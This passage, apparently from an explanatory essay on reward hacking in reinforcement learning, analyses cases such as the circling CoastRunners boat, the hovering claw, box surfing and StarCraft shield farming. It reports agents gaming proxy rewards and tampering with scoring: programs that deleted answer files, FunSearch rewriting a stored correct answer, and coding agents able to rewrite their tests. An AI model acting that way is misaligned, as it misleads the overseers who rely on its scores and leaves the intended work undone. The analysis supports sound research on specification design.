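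With $\gamma$ below 1, a loop can earn a little. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, a starting state with potential $-1$ and a loop of six steps. The shaping rewards around the loop add up to $1 - 0.99^6$, or about 0.06. But the loop also delays everything that comes after it. An agent that goes straight to the finish, where the potential is zero, collects shaping rewards worth exactly 1. An agent that first makes the loop collects 0.06 and then the same 1 six steps later, when it is worth only 0.94, so its total is also 1. The general reason is that in the sum over a run of $T$ steps all the intermediate potentials cancel:

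$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop may yield reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every policy that starts from a given state, so it doesn't change how policies rank. This makes it one of the few reward changes that are safe even by the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other shaping reward for transitions between states may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

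The boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) lacked this protection. Most people understand that the aim of the game, CoastRunners, is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI used the game's score as the reward. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was about 20 per cent higher than human players' and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

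No reward based on a potential could have produced this behaviour. At the end of a lap the boat is back where it started and the targets have reappeared, so any potential would be unchanged, but the agent has been rewarded for hitting three targets. If finishing the race meant hitting 30 targets, a circling agent would pass that score on its eleventh lap, however many points each target was worth. Agents in StarCraft II found another such loop by letting enemy shields recharge so they could damage them again.

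Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as poorly designed shaping, but OpenAI did not add them. The game's makers did, for people who already knew they were in a race. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent would probably not have circled on a course without the lagoon, so a designer cannot assess a reward without also looking at the environment. The circling was still not a simulation error, because OpenAI wanted an agent that could race in this very game, and the lagoon and the reappearing targets were part of it.

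Potential-based shaping preserves whatever behavior the original reward ranks highest, so adding it to the CoastRunners score would have left circling in first place. It can also mislead an agent during learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a grid with lava. The potential is minus the remaining distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance, and it becomes zero when an episode ends for any reason. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5. Over a complete episode, the shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so only the task's own reward separates the two outcomes. An agent that has not yet learned about that reward may favor the lava for a while.

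### Incomplete descriptions, substitute scores and fallible judges

Designers can also reward only the finished result, but then they have to describe that result completely. The robot arm that flipped its red Lego block instead of stacking it on the blue one exploited an incomplete description, because the reward measured only the height of the red block's bottom face. If the two blocks are equally tall, that face is one block's height above the table whether the red block is stacked on the blue one or upside down on the table. Both outcomes earned the same reward, and flipping is much easier than stacking.

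If flipping the block and stacking it earn the same proxy reward, a policy that flips reliably can outscore one that stacks less reliably. Suppose one policy flips the block every time, and another stacks it correctly nine times in ten and leaves it on the table the tenth time. The first policy earns more proxy reward, although it never stacks the block. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each condition is obvious once somebody has seen the arm flip the block, but a designer can easily miss one beforehand.

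NetHack has a clear goal, which is to fetch an amulet from deep in the dungeon and escape with it. Wins are rare, so researchers reward the game score as a stand-in, and the score goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there, neglecting the quest for the amulet.

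*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own report, confirms that some entries stayed near the top of the dungeon, where weak characters were safer from dangerous monsters but often starved. But it describes this restriction as intentional, and the three best entries overall were handwritten programs, so at least some of the camping may have been a programmer's decision rather than something an agent learned. The rules ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so the median decided the order, which encouraged competitors to protect their weakest characters.

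It is also unclear whether camping made the outcome any worse. The best entry's median score was 5,300, while the average winning run by a human scores 6.98 million. An agent that bad at the game would not have won by descending either, so if the true objective is strictly to win, camping lost nothing. The score is still a flawed proxy for winning, since some expert players try to win with as low a score as possible.

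The video game Pokémon Red provides a cleaner example of a substitute score. In an account published by Dharna and colleagues, Whidden describes rewarding an agent for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent left the first building quickly and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. When Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map, which shows that the flawed reward had been holding it back.

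OpenAI's suggested remedies for the boat race included asking people to judge an agent's behaviour. A person would notice that a boat going in circles is not racing. In 2017 researchers tested this approach on several tasks, including grasping an object with a simulated claw. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and the system learned a reward function from their choices. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The raters knew what a grasp was, but they saw the scene from only one angle and could not judge depth. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see.

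The claw example shows that a designer can have the right objective in mind and still reward the wrong behaviour when the judge has too little information. More feedback from the same camera angle would have repeated the error. Krakovna and colleagues add that a learned reward can also fail to generalise, even when every human judgement behind it is correct.

All these kinds of flaws can stay hidden early in training. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to expect this more often from better algorithms. A good algorithm finds an intricate exploit, while a poor one may be unable to find it and settle for something near the intended solution. The same reward can therefore work for one agent and fail for a more capable one.

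### Reward tampering

Reward tampering changes the scoring mechanism itself, which the boat, the arm and the Pokémon agent left intact. The collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues includes an early case. Researchers were evolving computer programs with a fitness function that compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were obviously broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and with no correct output left to compare against, the fitness function gave every program a perfect score.

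A related anecdote in the same collection is an ordinary reward exploit. An evolutionary system was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The system produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The tests worked as written. Restoring the scoring mechanism, locking it and scoring the same programs again would separate the two cases. The program that returns an empty list would still pass, but the programs that benefited from the deletion would fail.

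A test that also checked whether every item was still in the list would catch the empty list. But preventing the deletion called for different file permissions, because even a perfect comparison is useless if a candidate can delete one of the files being compared. Deleting the files also required the ability to change files used in the test, which returning an empty list did not. Some coding agents now have that ability and can rewrite the tests that are supposed to check their work.

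Krakovna and colleagues trace tampering to the assumption that an agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. This is reasonable in a sealed simulator, but in the real world the specification has a physical form, such as a file on a computer or a preference in somebody's head, and the agent may be able to affect it. In their example, a traffic system meant to satisfy its users could give good directions or nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach, and they see no clear line between the two.

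The line is also hard to draw in the formal theory. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the distinction "somewhat imprecise" because, they argue, a reward function could in principle forbid every kind of tampering, provided the state records its effects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), draws the line in a different place. It puts tampering in the same group as rewriting tests and camera-angle tricks, because all of these interfere with the medium through which people oversee the agent.

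By the narrower definition, the claw is a borderline case. By hovering in the right place, it misled the raters, and their mistaken answers changed the learned reward that scored it. But it did this through a channel its designers had opened on purpose, without touching the camera or editing anyone's answers. Deleting a file is clearly tampering. Even when a case is borderline, the distinction helps a designer decide whether to improve what the reward measures or restrict access to the scoring mechanism.

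### Why one repair does not do for both

Karl Sims's twitching swimmers exploited faulty simulated physics, so neither a better reward measure nor protection against tampering would have helped. He wanted creatures that swam fast, and in the simulated water they did. If a designer replaces the proxy reward $\tilde r$ with the true objective $r^*$ but keeps the faulty simulated dynamics $\tilde T$, training searches for the policy with the highest $J(\pi; r^*, \tilde T)$, which correctly scores events that could not happen in reality. Similarly, the agent trained in the learned Doom model was rightly rewarded for surviving, but it survived because fireballs vanished in the model in a way they would not in the real game.

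If only the dynamics are corrected, training maximises $J(\pi; \tilde r, T^*)$, where $T^*$ is the true dynamics and the reward $\tilde r$ is still flawed. The Lego arm would have flipped a real block as readily as a simulated one, for just as high a reward. Better physics might even make a reward exploit more dependable, because the agent can practise it under the conditions where it will later use it.

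Designers sometimes suppress a simulator exploit by changing the reward, or a reward exploit by changing the simulator. A penalty for rapid twitching would probably have stopped the swimmers, and targets that stayed down would have stopped the boat from circling. But the penalty would not have fixed the integration errors, which the swimmers could still have exploited with some other movement. And a CoastRunners agent whose targets stayed down would still have earned nothing for finishing, so it might have hit every target and then drifted. Such patches are also harder to make outside a game. A programmer can quickly remove a lagoon from a race course, but a city whose traffic controller exploits a particular junction may have to keep the junction.

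*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that whenever faulty dynamics reverse the order of two policies, some faulty reward could have caused a reversal between the same two policies in the correct environment. It also shows that a faulty reward can cause reversals that faulty dynamics cannot. Suppose a robot earns a point each time it presses the left button, but its owner wanted it to press the right one. The reward depends only on the robot's action, so its policies rank in the same order under any dynamics, and no change to the simulator affects the mistake.

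## Valid strategies nobody foresaw

Some surprising strategies are valid and require no fix to the simulator or the reward. Researchers often call them creative. Lehman and colleagues use what they call the standard definition of creativity, which requires an invention to be original and effective. That definition was enough for them to show that evolution inside a computer can be inventive too, but it does not separate valid strategies from exploits, because a successful exploit is also original and effective.

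A program from the University of Freiburg that learned to play the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that completes the first level without the game going on to the second. The platforms start to blink and the score climbs rapidly. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. The strategy was certainly original and, judged by the score, about 40 times as effective as any earlier one.

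"Effective" needs a standard, and every successful exploit is effective by the standard of the proxy reward. A valid strategy must therefore meet two further conditions. It must work in the target environment, which rules out exploits of simulation errors, and the designer must accept it after learning how it works, which is meant to rule out reward exploits. The designer's acceptance stands in for whether the strategy serves the true objective, which is harder to observe.

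### A move in Go and a bet in poker

AlphaGo's Move 37 easily meets both conditions. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team at the match, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. Go's rules are exact and easy to program, so AlphaGo trained under the same dynamics it faced in the match. It was rewarded for winning, which was what its designers wanted. Professionals have since studied the unconventional play of AlphaGo and its successor and adopted some of it.

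The poker program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, partly by making enormous bets. Noam Brown, who led the team, said a human would usually bet between $25 and $100 with $100 in the pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had long ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with weak players who went all in for no reason.

Some arithmetic shows why an overbet can work. Suppose the pot holds $P$ and a player bets $B$. The opponent's hand is good enough to beat a bluff but nothing else. Calling means risking $B$ to win $P + B$, so it breaks even when the share of bluffs among such bets is

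$$q = \frac{B}{P + 2B}.$$

For a bet of $100 into a pot of $100, $q$ is one third, and for a bet of $10,000 into the same pot it is 49.8 per cent. A player who overbets with the best possible hands can therefore add almost one bluff for each of them without making a call profitable. An opponent with the second-best possible hand then faces a hard decision, and Brown remembers experts thinking for five minutes in such spots. A weak player who overbets with too many poor hands gets called.

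The professionals also had an unusually good chance to learn how the strategy worked. Every evening they received a log of the cards Libratus had held in each hand, including cards that would normally have stayed hidden, and they still lost. Brown says that overbetting more was one of the main changes they planned to make afterwards, and that overbetting has become much more popular in high-stakes games.

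### Counting steps on four trails

The environment condition is harder to apply when the designer has not decided what the target is. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, which gained energy by following a trail of nutrients and lost energy by stepping off it. The organisms could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best one to go one step too far. One organism evolved a way to count its steps and got a perfect score.

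The original account, *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013), is less tidy. It reports that the counter appeared in only one of 50 populations. The organisms evolved on four trails, two with only right turns and two with only left turns. On the left-turn trails, the counting organism still stepped off the end. On the right-turn trails, it turned round at a set distance and retraced its path without penalty. Each new step along the trail doubled its energy bonus and each step off the trail cancelled a doubling, so by avoiding that last step it ended with twice the bonus.

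Grabowski and colleagues then tested the organism on new trails. When they lengthened a familiar right-turn trail, it turned back before reaching the end. On an unfamiliar left-turn trail, it went the wrong way at the first turn and never copied itself. The counter therefore meets the environment condition only if the target is the four original trails rather than trails in general.

The researchers welcomed the counter anyway, because they were studying how the use of memory evolves and had found a complex behaviour that they had never directly selected for. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were less pleased with a similar trick. They wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous, but happened to present food and poison in strict alternation. The evolved networks ignored the food and reversed whatever result they had last received. Both tricks depended on a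 regularity in the training environment, but the second let the networks avoid the learning that the team wanted to study, so the team randomised the order.

### Walking on elbows and leaving out rules

Researchers disagree in print about the elbow-walking robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. They classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, with five levels per foot, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. Before any damage occurred, an algorithm searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each combination and found gaits for about 13,000. The team assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

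Lehman and colleagues count this among their "legitimate solutions", but Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit and compare it to a simulated humanoid that fell over and slid along on its hips. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped write both papers, and Clune had also worked on the robot, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the disagreement.

The environment condition does not settle the case, because Lehman and colleagues show elbow walking in a simulated robot. Cully and colleagues assign low confidence to every simulated gait until the physical robot has tried it. A damaged robot typically tried about eight gaits, in roughly a minute, before finding one that worked. If elbow walking relied on a simulation error, a physical trial would reveal it.

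Lehman and colleagues have the better case for accepting the elbow-walking gait. The search was meant to find as many different ways of walking as possible in case the ordinary ones became unusable, and a robot with six broken feet would need to walk on its elbows. The researchers used foot contact to describe gaits but didn't require the robot to use its feet. A designer who needed the robot to carry a load on its back would reasonably reject the same gait.

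Babak Hodjat's multiplexer program also looked like cheating. A multiplexer is a switch that uses some of its inputs to select which of the others to pass on. Hodjat used the problem to test a computing platform, which evolved programs with fewer rules than the task seemed to need. The experimenters suspected a scoring error, so they checked one of these programs on every possible case, and it was right every time.

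The program had saved space by relying on the order in which the platform's logic engine evaluated its rules. Suppose the first rule forwards input B if a switch is on, and the second forwards input A if the switch is off. If the engine stops at the first rule that applies, the second rule can be shortened to "forward A", because the engine reaches it only when the switch is off.

Few strategies can be tested this completely, and even this test covers only engines with the same evaluation order. Lehman and colleagues compare the program with a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two frequencies. The circuit did this perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature and with that particular chip's manufacturing quirks. Copies of a logic engine can all share one evaluation order, but chips and room temperatures vary, so the circuit fails the environment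 condition for almost any target other than Thompson's own setup.

### What acceptance depends on

Whether a loophole is acceptable depends on the designer's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, succeeding through a loophole is acceptable and even a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. They consider the same ingenuity a problem when someone actually wants the agent to stack blocks. By this reasoning, exploiting the Q\*bert bug is welcome in a test of algorithms, but not in a program that a games company sells for judging how hard new levels are. Even in a test, a million points from one bug is poor evidence of how well an algorithm would do at another game.

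Designers often discover what they will accept only when they see it. Poker professionals kept the overbet, but physicists turned down a new technique for running a fusion reactor. Researchers were training a neural network to control a tokamak, a reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. According to Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, a controller kept the plasma stable by using coils intended for something else. The physicists were surprised that this worked, but it put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. They agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break something. The team removed those coils from the controller's set of actions and retrained it successfully.

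Using the coils was a reward exploit even before the physicists refused it, because the true objective takes into account side effects that the designer would object to. The physicists had always known that straining the machine was a bad idea, but nobody had put this into the reward. The overbet had no hidden side effect of this kind. The rules had always allowed a bet of any size, and both sides wanted to win money.

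People may also refuse a strategy because of its risks, even when it does better on average. Diplodocus, a Meta AI program, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players cannot talk. It often played Germany, traditionally an army power, as a naval power. This left Germany's western border weak, so the strategy depended on France not attacking. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspects that he and others could improve their average results by copying this opening. He still won't play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Training that maximises average reward doesn't account for that preference unless someone builds it into the reward.

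Acceptance can also be a mistake. If the physicists had not known how much strain the machine could take, they would have seen a stable plasma and approved. A designer's approval is evidence that a strategy serves the true objective, but it is only as good as the designer's understanding of what the strategy does. The people who approved the hovering claw in the grasping experiment understood very little of what it was doing. Refusals can be wrong too, as when strong poker players dismissed overbets because of who usually made them.

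### One search, both kinds of result

Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block and Move 37 on one spectrum, labeled by how correct the task specification is, with no objective dividing line. This view has some merit, because specifications can be more or less wrong and side effects can be more or less serious. A physicist might tolerate slight strain on the coils in exchange for a much longer-lasting plasma and have no firm view on how much strain was too much.

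But the correctness of a specification is a property of the task, and the same task can produce both kinds of solution. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, the same reward and simulated playground led to barricades built from blocks, which the researchers had hoped for, and later to box surfing, which they had not. Both strategies therefore get the same score on a scale that grades the specification. The environment and acceptance conditions apply to each strategy separately, so one strategy can meet them while the other fails. Whether a strategy meets them depends on what the designer wants, but there is still a fact about it, just as there is a fact about whether a shoe fits a particular foot. The spectrum view is most convincing when the designer has not decided what she wants.

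The search receives only a score, so it cannot separate the two kinds. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, produced both. In FunSearch, a language model writes and revises short programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It led to the biggest improvement in 20 years in the size such sets are known to reach.

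FunSearch also produced programs that exploited the evaluator. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs changed their own input data, and others returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones. In one case, FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match, which is reward tampering.

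Novikov thinks that asking for code probably invites more of this than asking for a more restricted kind of object. A search over plain lists of points would have given the system fewer ways to cheat, but the researchers would have missed the clue that led to the record. When they read the code for a variant of the problem, they noticed that it used each coordinate's position only through its remainder after division by four. This suggested that the resulting set would stay the same under certain rearrangements of the coordinates, and it did. They then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry and quickly found much larger ones.

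A designer could suppress surprises by penalising moves that human experts would not make, which would have discouraged Move 37, or by discarding programs that seem too short, which would have thrown out the multiplexer program. Checking results afterwards keeps such discoveries, though the effort required depends on the problem. A separate program can confirm that no three points of a cap set lie in a line, but judging the tokamak controller took people who knew what the coils could bear. Restrictions can then be narrow, like the removal of those coils. Restricting the search to symmetric sets even improved it, but the researchers could not have chosen that restriction until they had found the symmetry through a freer search.

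## Box surfing and other cases that are hard to classify

FunSearch's cheating programs were easy to tell from its record-breaking ones once somebody had read the code. Box surfing is harder to classify, because the researchers who know exactly how it works have described it as both an achievement and a fault. It emerged when Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, hoping that competition alone would lead the agents to use objects as tools (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019).

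### The game and its six stages

The arena contains one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The MuJoCo physics engine simulates their movement and collisions. A round lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move during the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and no agent earns a reward in that period. At every later step, each hider earns 1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

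An agent can turn and push itself in any horizontal direction. It can grab the nearest object, which binds the two together until the agent lets go. It can also lock an object in place, and then only the agent's own team can unlock it. The agents trained by playing against each other, so each team's improvements changed the problem the other team had to solve. Baker and colleagues counted six stages in this process, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the date of the last one.

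| Stage | New behaviour | Rounds played by then |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Hiders run and seekers chase | – |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them there | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers surf on boxes | about 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock the boxes as well | about 458 million |

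These figures are approximate. Elsewhere in their paper, Baker and colleagues give 132 million rounds for reaching stage 4.

The researchers expected stage 4 to be the last, since locking the ramps far from the shelter seemed to leave the seekers without a tool. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter, but this only partly worked. Their average reward kept falling after they discovered this defense, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

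### Why the box moves

A person standing on a box cannot drive it along with a steady push. The feet push the box backwards as hard as the box pushes the person forwards. These forces cancel for the person and box together, so the only outside horizontal force is friction from the floor. A person can shuffle a box along in jerks, because friction holds the box still during the gentler half of each movement, but could not chase hiders that way.

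The simulated agents had no such difficulty. Their movement action applied a force $F$ directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent of mass $m$ grabs a box of mass $M$ beneath it, and the floor resists with friction $f$, the two accelerate together at

$$a = \frac{F - f}{m + M}$$

whenever $F$ is larger than $f$. For the person's steady push, the outside force $F$ is zero.

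Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator. That is slightly inaccurate, because MuJoCo was computing the effect of a force that the environment's designers had specified. Baker and colleagues list surfing among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and mention inaccuracies of the physics simulation separately. A robot with a large enough propeller on its back could push against the air and ride a box this way, so the rule is wrong only for agents that are supposed to walk or roll.

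Randomizing the arena did not discourage surfing, because the push rule was the same in every version. The randomization may well have helped surfing emerge. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and rooms, training never got past stage 4, so a designer who tested only that simpler arena would not have learned that surfing was possible.

### Valid strategy or exploit

Quanta Magazine presents box surfing as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined, and notes that nothing in the algorithms prohibited climbing on boxes. Bowen Baker told the magazine that the team had not expected it but found it exciting. In its post, OpenAI counts surfing among six strategies, "some of which we did not know our environment supported". The hiders also learned to defend against surfing, as players often do against strong tactics.

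The same researchers have described it much less warmly. Baker and colleagues call the behaviours on their list of inaccuracies "unwanted", and say that finding ways to generate environments without them is an important direction for research. In a message posted on 17 September 2019 and reproduced by The Sociable, a technology news site, OpenAI said the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics".

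Two of the arguments that box surfing is a valid strategy are weak. Every exploit obeys the rules as implemented, including the twitching of Karl Sims's swimmers, so surfing isn't valid just because it does too. The hiders' defence against surfing shows only that both teams were training in the same world. If seekers had learned to pass through walls, hiders might have learned to stay away from walls, but that would not be evidence that the walls worked correctly.

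How to classify box surfing depends on the target environment. If the target is the game as programmed, the push rule is a real feature of it, and the designers overlooked the rule's consequences. Surfing works there and finds hiders, so it is an unforeseen valid strategy, as long as finding hiders is all the designers want. If the target is a physical arena with walking robots, the push rule is a simulation error, and surfing is a dynamics exploit that would fail on the first attempt.

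Baker and colleagues never had to choose a reading, because their agents stayed in simulation, even for later tests of whether their skills carried over to other tasks. Their stated aims lean towards the physical reading, since they wanted physically grounded skills relevant to humans. On that reading, stage 6 is also suspect, because a physically possible behaviour can get all its value from another agent's exploit. A real robot could lock a box, but in a real arena, where no seeker can surf, doing so would waste preparation time.

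A designer can reject a strategy that works in a game even when the game itself is the target. Lehman and colleagues describe NERO, a video game in which players train robots that evolve during play. Players could build walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that used a little-known bug in the game engine to carry them straight up the walls. The developers removed the wiggle because it made the players' walls pointless.

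### Running away and pushing ramps through walls

Hide-and-seek produced other surprises that are also hard to classify. According to Dharna and colleagues, the playground had no edge in early versions, and hiders used their head start to pick up a piece of wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues say hiders who did this always won. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the findings in 2019, says hiders learned it only in rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area.

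Endless running is mainly a reward exploit. Running away would work on real ground, at least until the runner reached a fence or got tired, and the physics is sound apart from the infinite floor and the tireless hiders. But the designers left out the limit that children usually set on how far anyone may go, so hiders can earn full reward for staying hidden without playing the game the designers wanted.

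Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which forced them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. A real wall would stop the ramp, so if the goal is behavior that would work in the physical world, this is a simulation error, like the ground that Nick Cheney's soft robots sank into. In the game as programmed, however, it works as well as box surfing does. Anyone who accepts surfing because the code allows it also has to accept pushing ramps through walls, or give another reason to treat the two differently, such as wanting tactics that a human player might try.

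Packt Hub mentions another trick, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. Real physics may allow part of this. A runner who turns all of their speed $v$ into height rises by $v^2/2g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At five metres per second, that is about 1.3 metres. A higher launch would need energy from another source, such as the agent continuing to push itself in mid-air or an error in how the engine handles contact. Whether the trick counts as exploiting a simulation error could therefore depend on the height of the wall.

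### Sorting cases by their repair

Dharna and colleagues sort cases by their remedy into flawed rewards and exploited environments, which avoids questions about targets. They concede that endless running could have gone under either heading, because the researchers in that case both added walls and penalised agents for leaving.

Two stories about StarCraft II are also hard to classify. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of one army and sees only that unit's surroundings. The game's built-in program controls the other army. The goal is to win as often as possible. By default, agents earn reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for victory, but researchers can switch to a sparse reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

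In the team's first experiments, which did not reward damage, the agents ran out of the control area and left the built-in program to fight for them. Jakob Foerster, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that the scores were rising and that, until somebody watched the agents, the team believed they were learning to fight. Changing the boundary solved the problem, but deducting points each time the program took over would have given the agents the same reason to stay and fight.

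The two comparisons classify this case without considering how it was repaired. The battles were the target environment, and the strategy did well in them. It failed the objective comparison because the researchers wanted to measure how well learning agents cooperate, and a win by the built-in program doesn't measure that. The published benchmark reflects the same concern. StarCraft units normally return fire without orders, but Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the learning side so that the agents would have to find tactics themselves. Running off the field was therefore a reward exploit, even though the designers fixed it by changing the game world.

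In the second story, the enemies are Protoss, a race in the game whose units have shields that grow back if nobody hits them for a while. Suppose an enemy has 50 points of shield and 50 of health. Killing it at once earns 100 points for damage plus a bonus for the kill. Stripping the shield, letting it recover and then killing the enemy earns 150 plus the same bonus. The agents learned to strip the shield and let it recover repeatedly.

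Dharna and colleagues classify shield farming as a case of flawed rewards, but a designer could stop it by changing either the world, so that shields don't regrow, or the reward, so that agents lose points as the shield recovers. With the deduction, a full cycle of damage and recovery earns no net reward, just as a loop earns none under potential-based shaping. The sparse reward would also end the farming, but the agents ran away from the battle under that kind of reward.

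### Blocking a transition or penalising it

There is a general reason why so many cases can be repaired in either the simulator or the reward. Suppose the owner of the warehouse robot has already made the scanner count each parcel only once. Driving through the thin wall now earns the most in the simulator, at 30 points a shift, against 20 for using the ramp and 10 for ordinary carrying. The owner can repair the collision code, so that a robot driving at the wall stays where it is, or she can leave the wall as it is and deduct $p$ points each time the robot passes through.

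If a shift always earns between 0 and 30 points before fines, and the robot can always stand still, then any fine $p$ above 30 has the same effect on the best policy as making the wall solid. From the moment a policy first goes through the wall, it earns at most $30 - p$ over the rest of the shift, which is negative. Standing still instead would earn at least 0, so a policy that sometimes goes through the wall cannot be the best one.

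The best policy under the fine must therefore be one that never goes through, and such policies earn the same whether the wall is solid or merely expensive. A solid wall creates no new opportunities either, because a robot that bumps into it could have wasted the same time by waiting. Let $c$ be 1 on a step that goes through the wall and 0 on any other step, and let $\tilde T_{\text{solid}}$ be the simulator with its wall repaired. Then

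$$\max_\pi J(\pi;\tilde r - p\,c,\tilde T) = \max_\pi J(\pi;\tilde r,\tilde T_{\text{solid}}) = 20,$$

and the ramp wins either way. The argument applies to any transition that a designer wants to forbid, as long as the agent makes it only by choice, always has a permitted alternative, and faces a large enough penalty every time.

Each of those conditions can fail. Suppose the shift lasts eight hours, and a trip takes 23 minutes down the ramp or 16 through the wall. Twenty ramp trips leave 20 minutes, too little for another ramp trip but enough for one through the wall. With a fine of half a point, the best policy is to take the ramp twenty times and the wall once, for 20.5 points. The fine appears to work because a robot that used the wall all day would earn only 15. In this warehouse the fine has to exceed one point, the most that a single trip through the wall can add.

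The penalty in hide-and-seek shows how much the size of a penalty matters. After the preparation phase, 144 steps remain, and a hider who would otherwise be in view throughout gains 2 points per step by running away, or 288 points in total before any discount for delay. A single 10-point penalty would have been far too small to offset that gain, but the penalty applies at every step outside the square, where 10 points easily outweigh the 2 at stake.

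A fine also works only if someone detects the violation. Doubling the fine makes up for a sensor that misses half of all crossings at random, but no fine is large enough if the sensor always misses one corner of the wall and the robot can learn which corner. Barriers can have gaps too. In the main arena, the vanishing ramps got past both kinds of protection, because the wall let them through and the penalty for leaving applied to agents, not to objects. In a simpler arena, Baker and colleagues did penalise agents for taking objects outside.

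A heavy fine and a solid wall also have different effects when accidents can happen. If a robot working beside the wall occasionally slips through by mistake, the fine teaches it to avoid the whole aisle, while a solid wall lets it work there safely.

Changing a reward can affect training even when the best policy stays the same. In another game tested by Baker and colleagues, hiders had to protect food from seekers. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while they were still unable to move and walled them in with boxes, rather than building a large fort around the food as the researchers had expected. They learned this trick with or without a penalty for going too close to the outer wall, but the penalty affected how long it took. In the original version, where hiders lost a point for doing so only after the preparation phase, the trick took about 70 billion samples of experience to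 appear. Removing the penalty halved that number, and applying it throughout the game doubled that number. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders used a long box to push the seekers into the corner while staying away from the wall themselves.

### Where the two comparisons mislead

Sorting by repair fails because one behaviour can have two repairs. The environment and objective comparisons avoid that problem, but they can also mislead, as the Atari game Q\*bert shows. The University of Freiburg's agent found a bug in the same version of the game that the researchers used to score it, so its score did not drop between training and testing. If the objective is a high score, the exploit also passes the objective comparison, so both comparisons give the same result for it as for Move 37.

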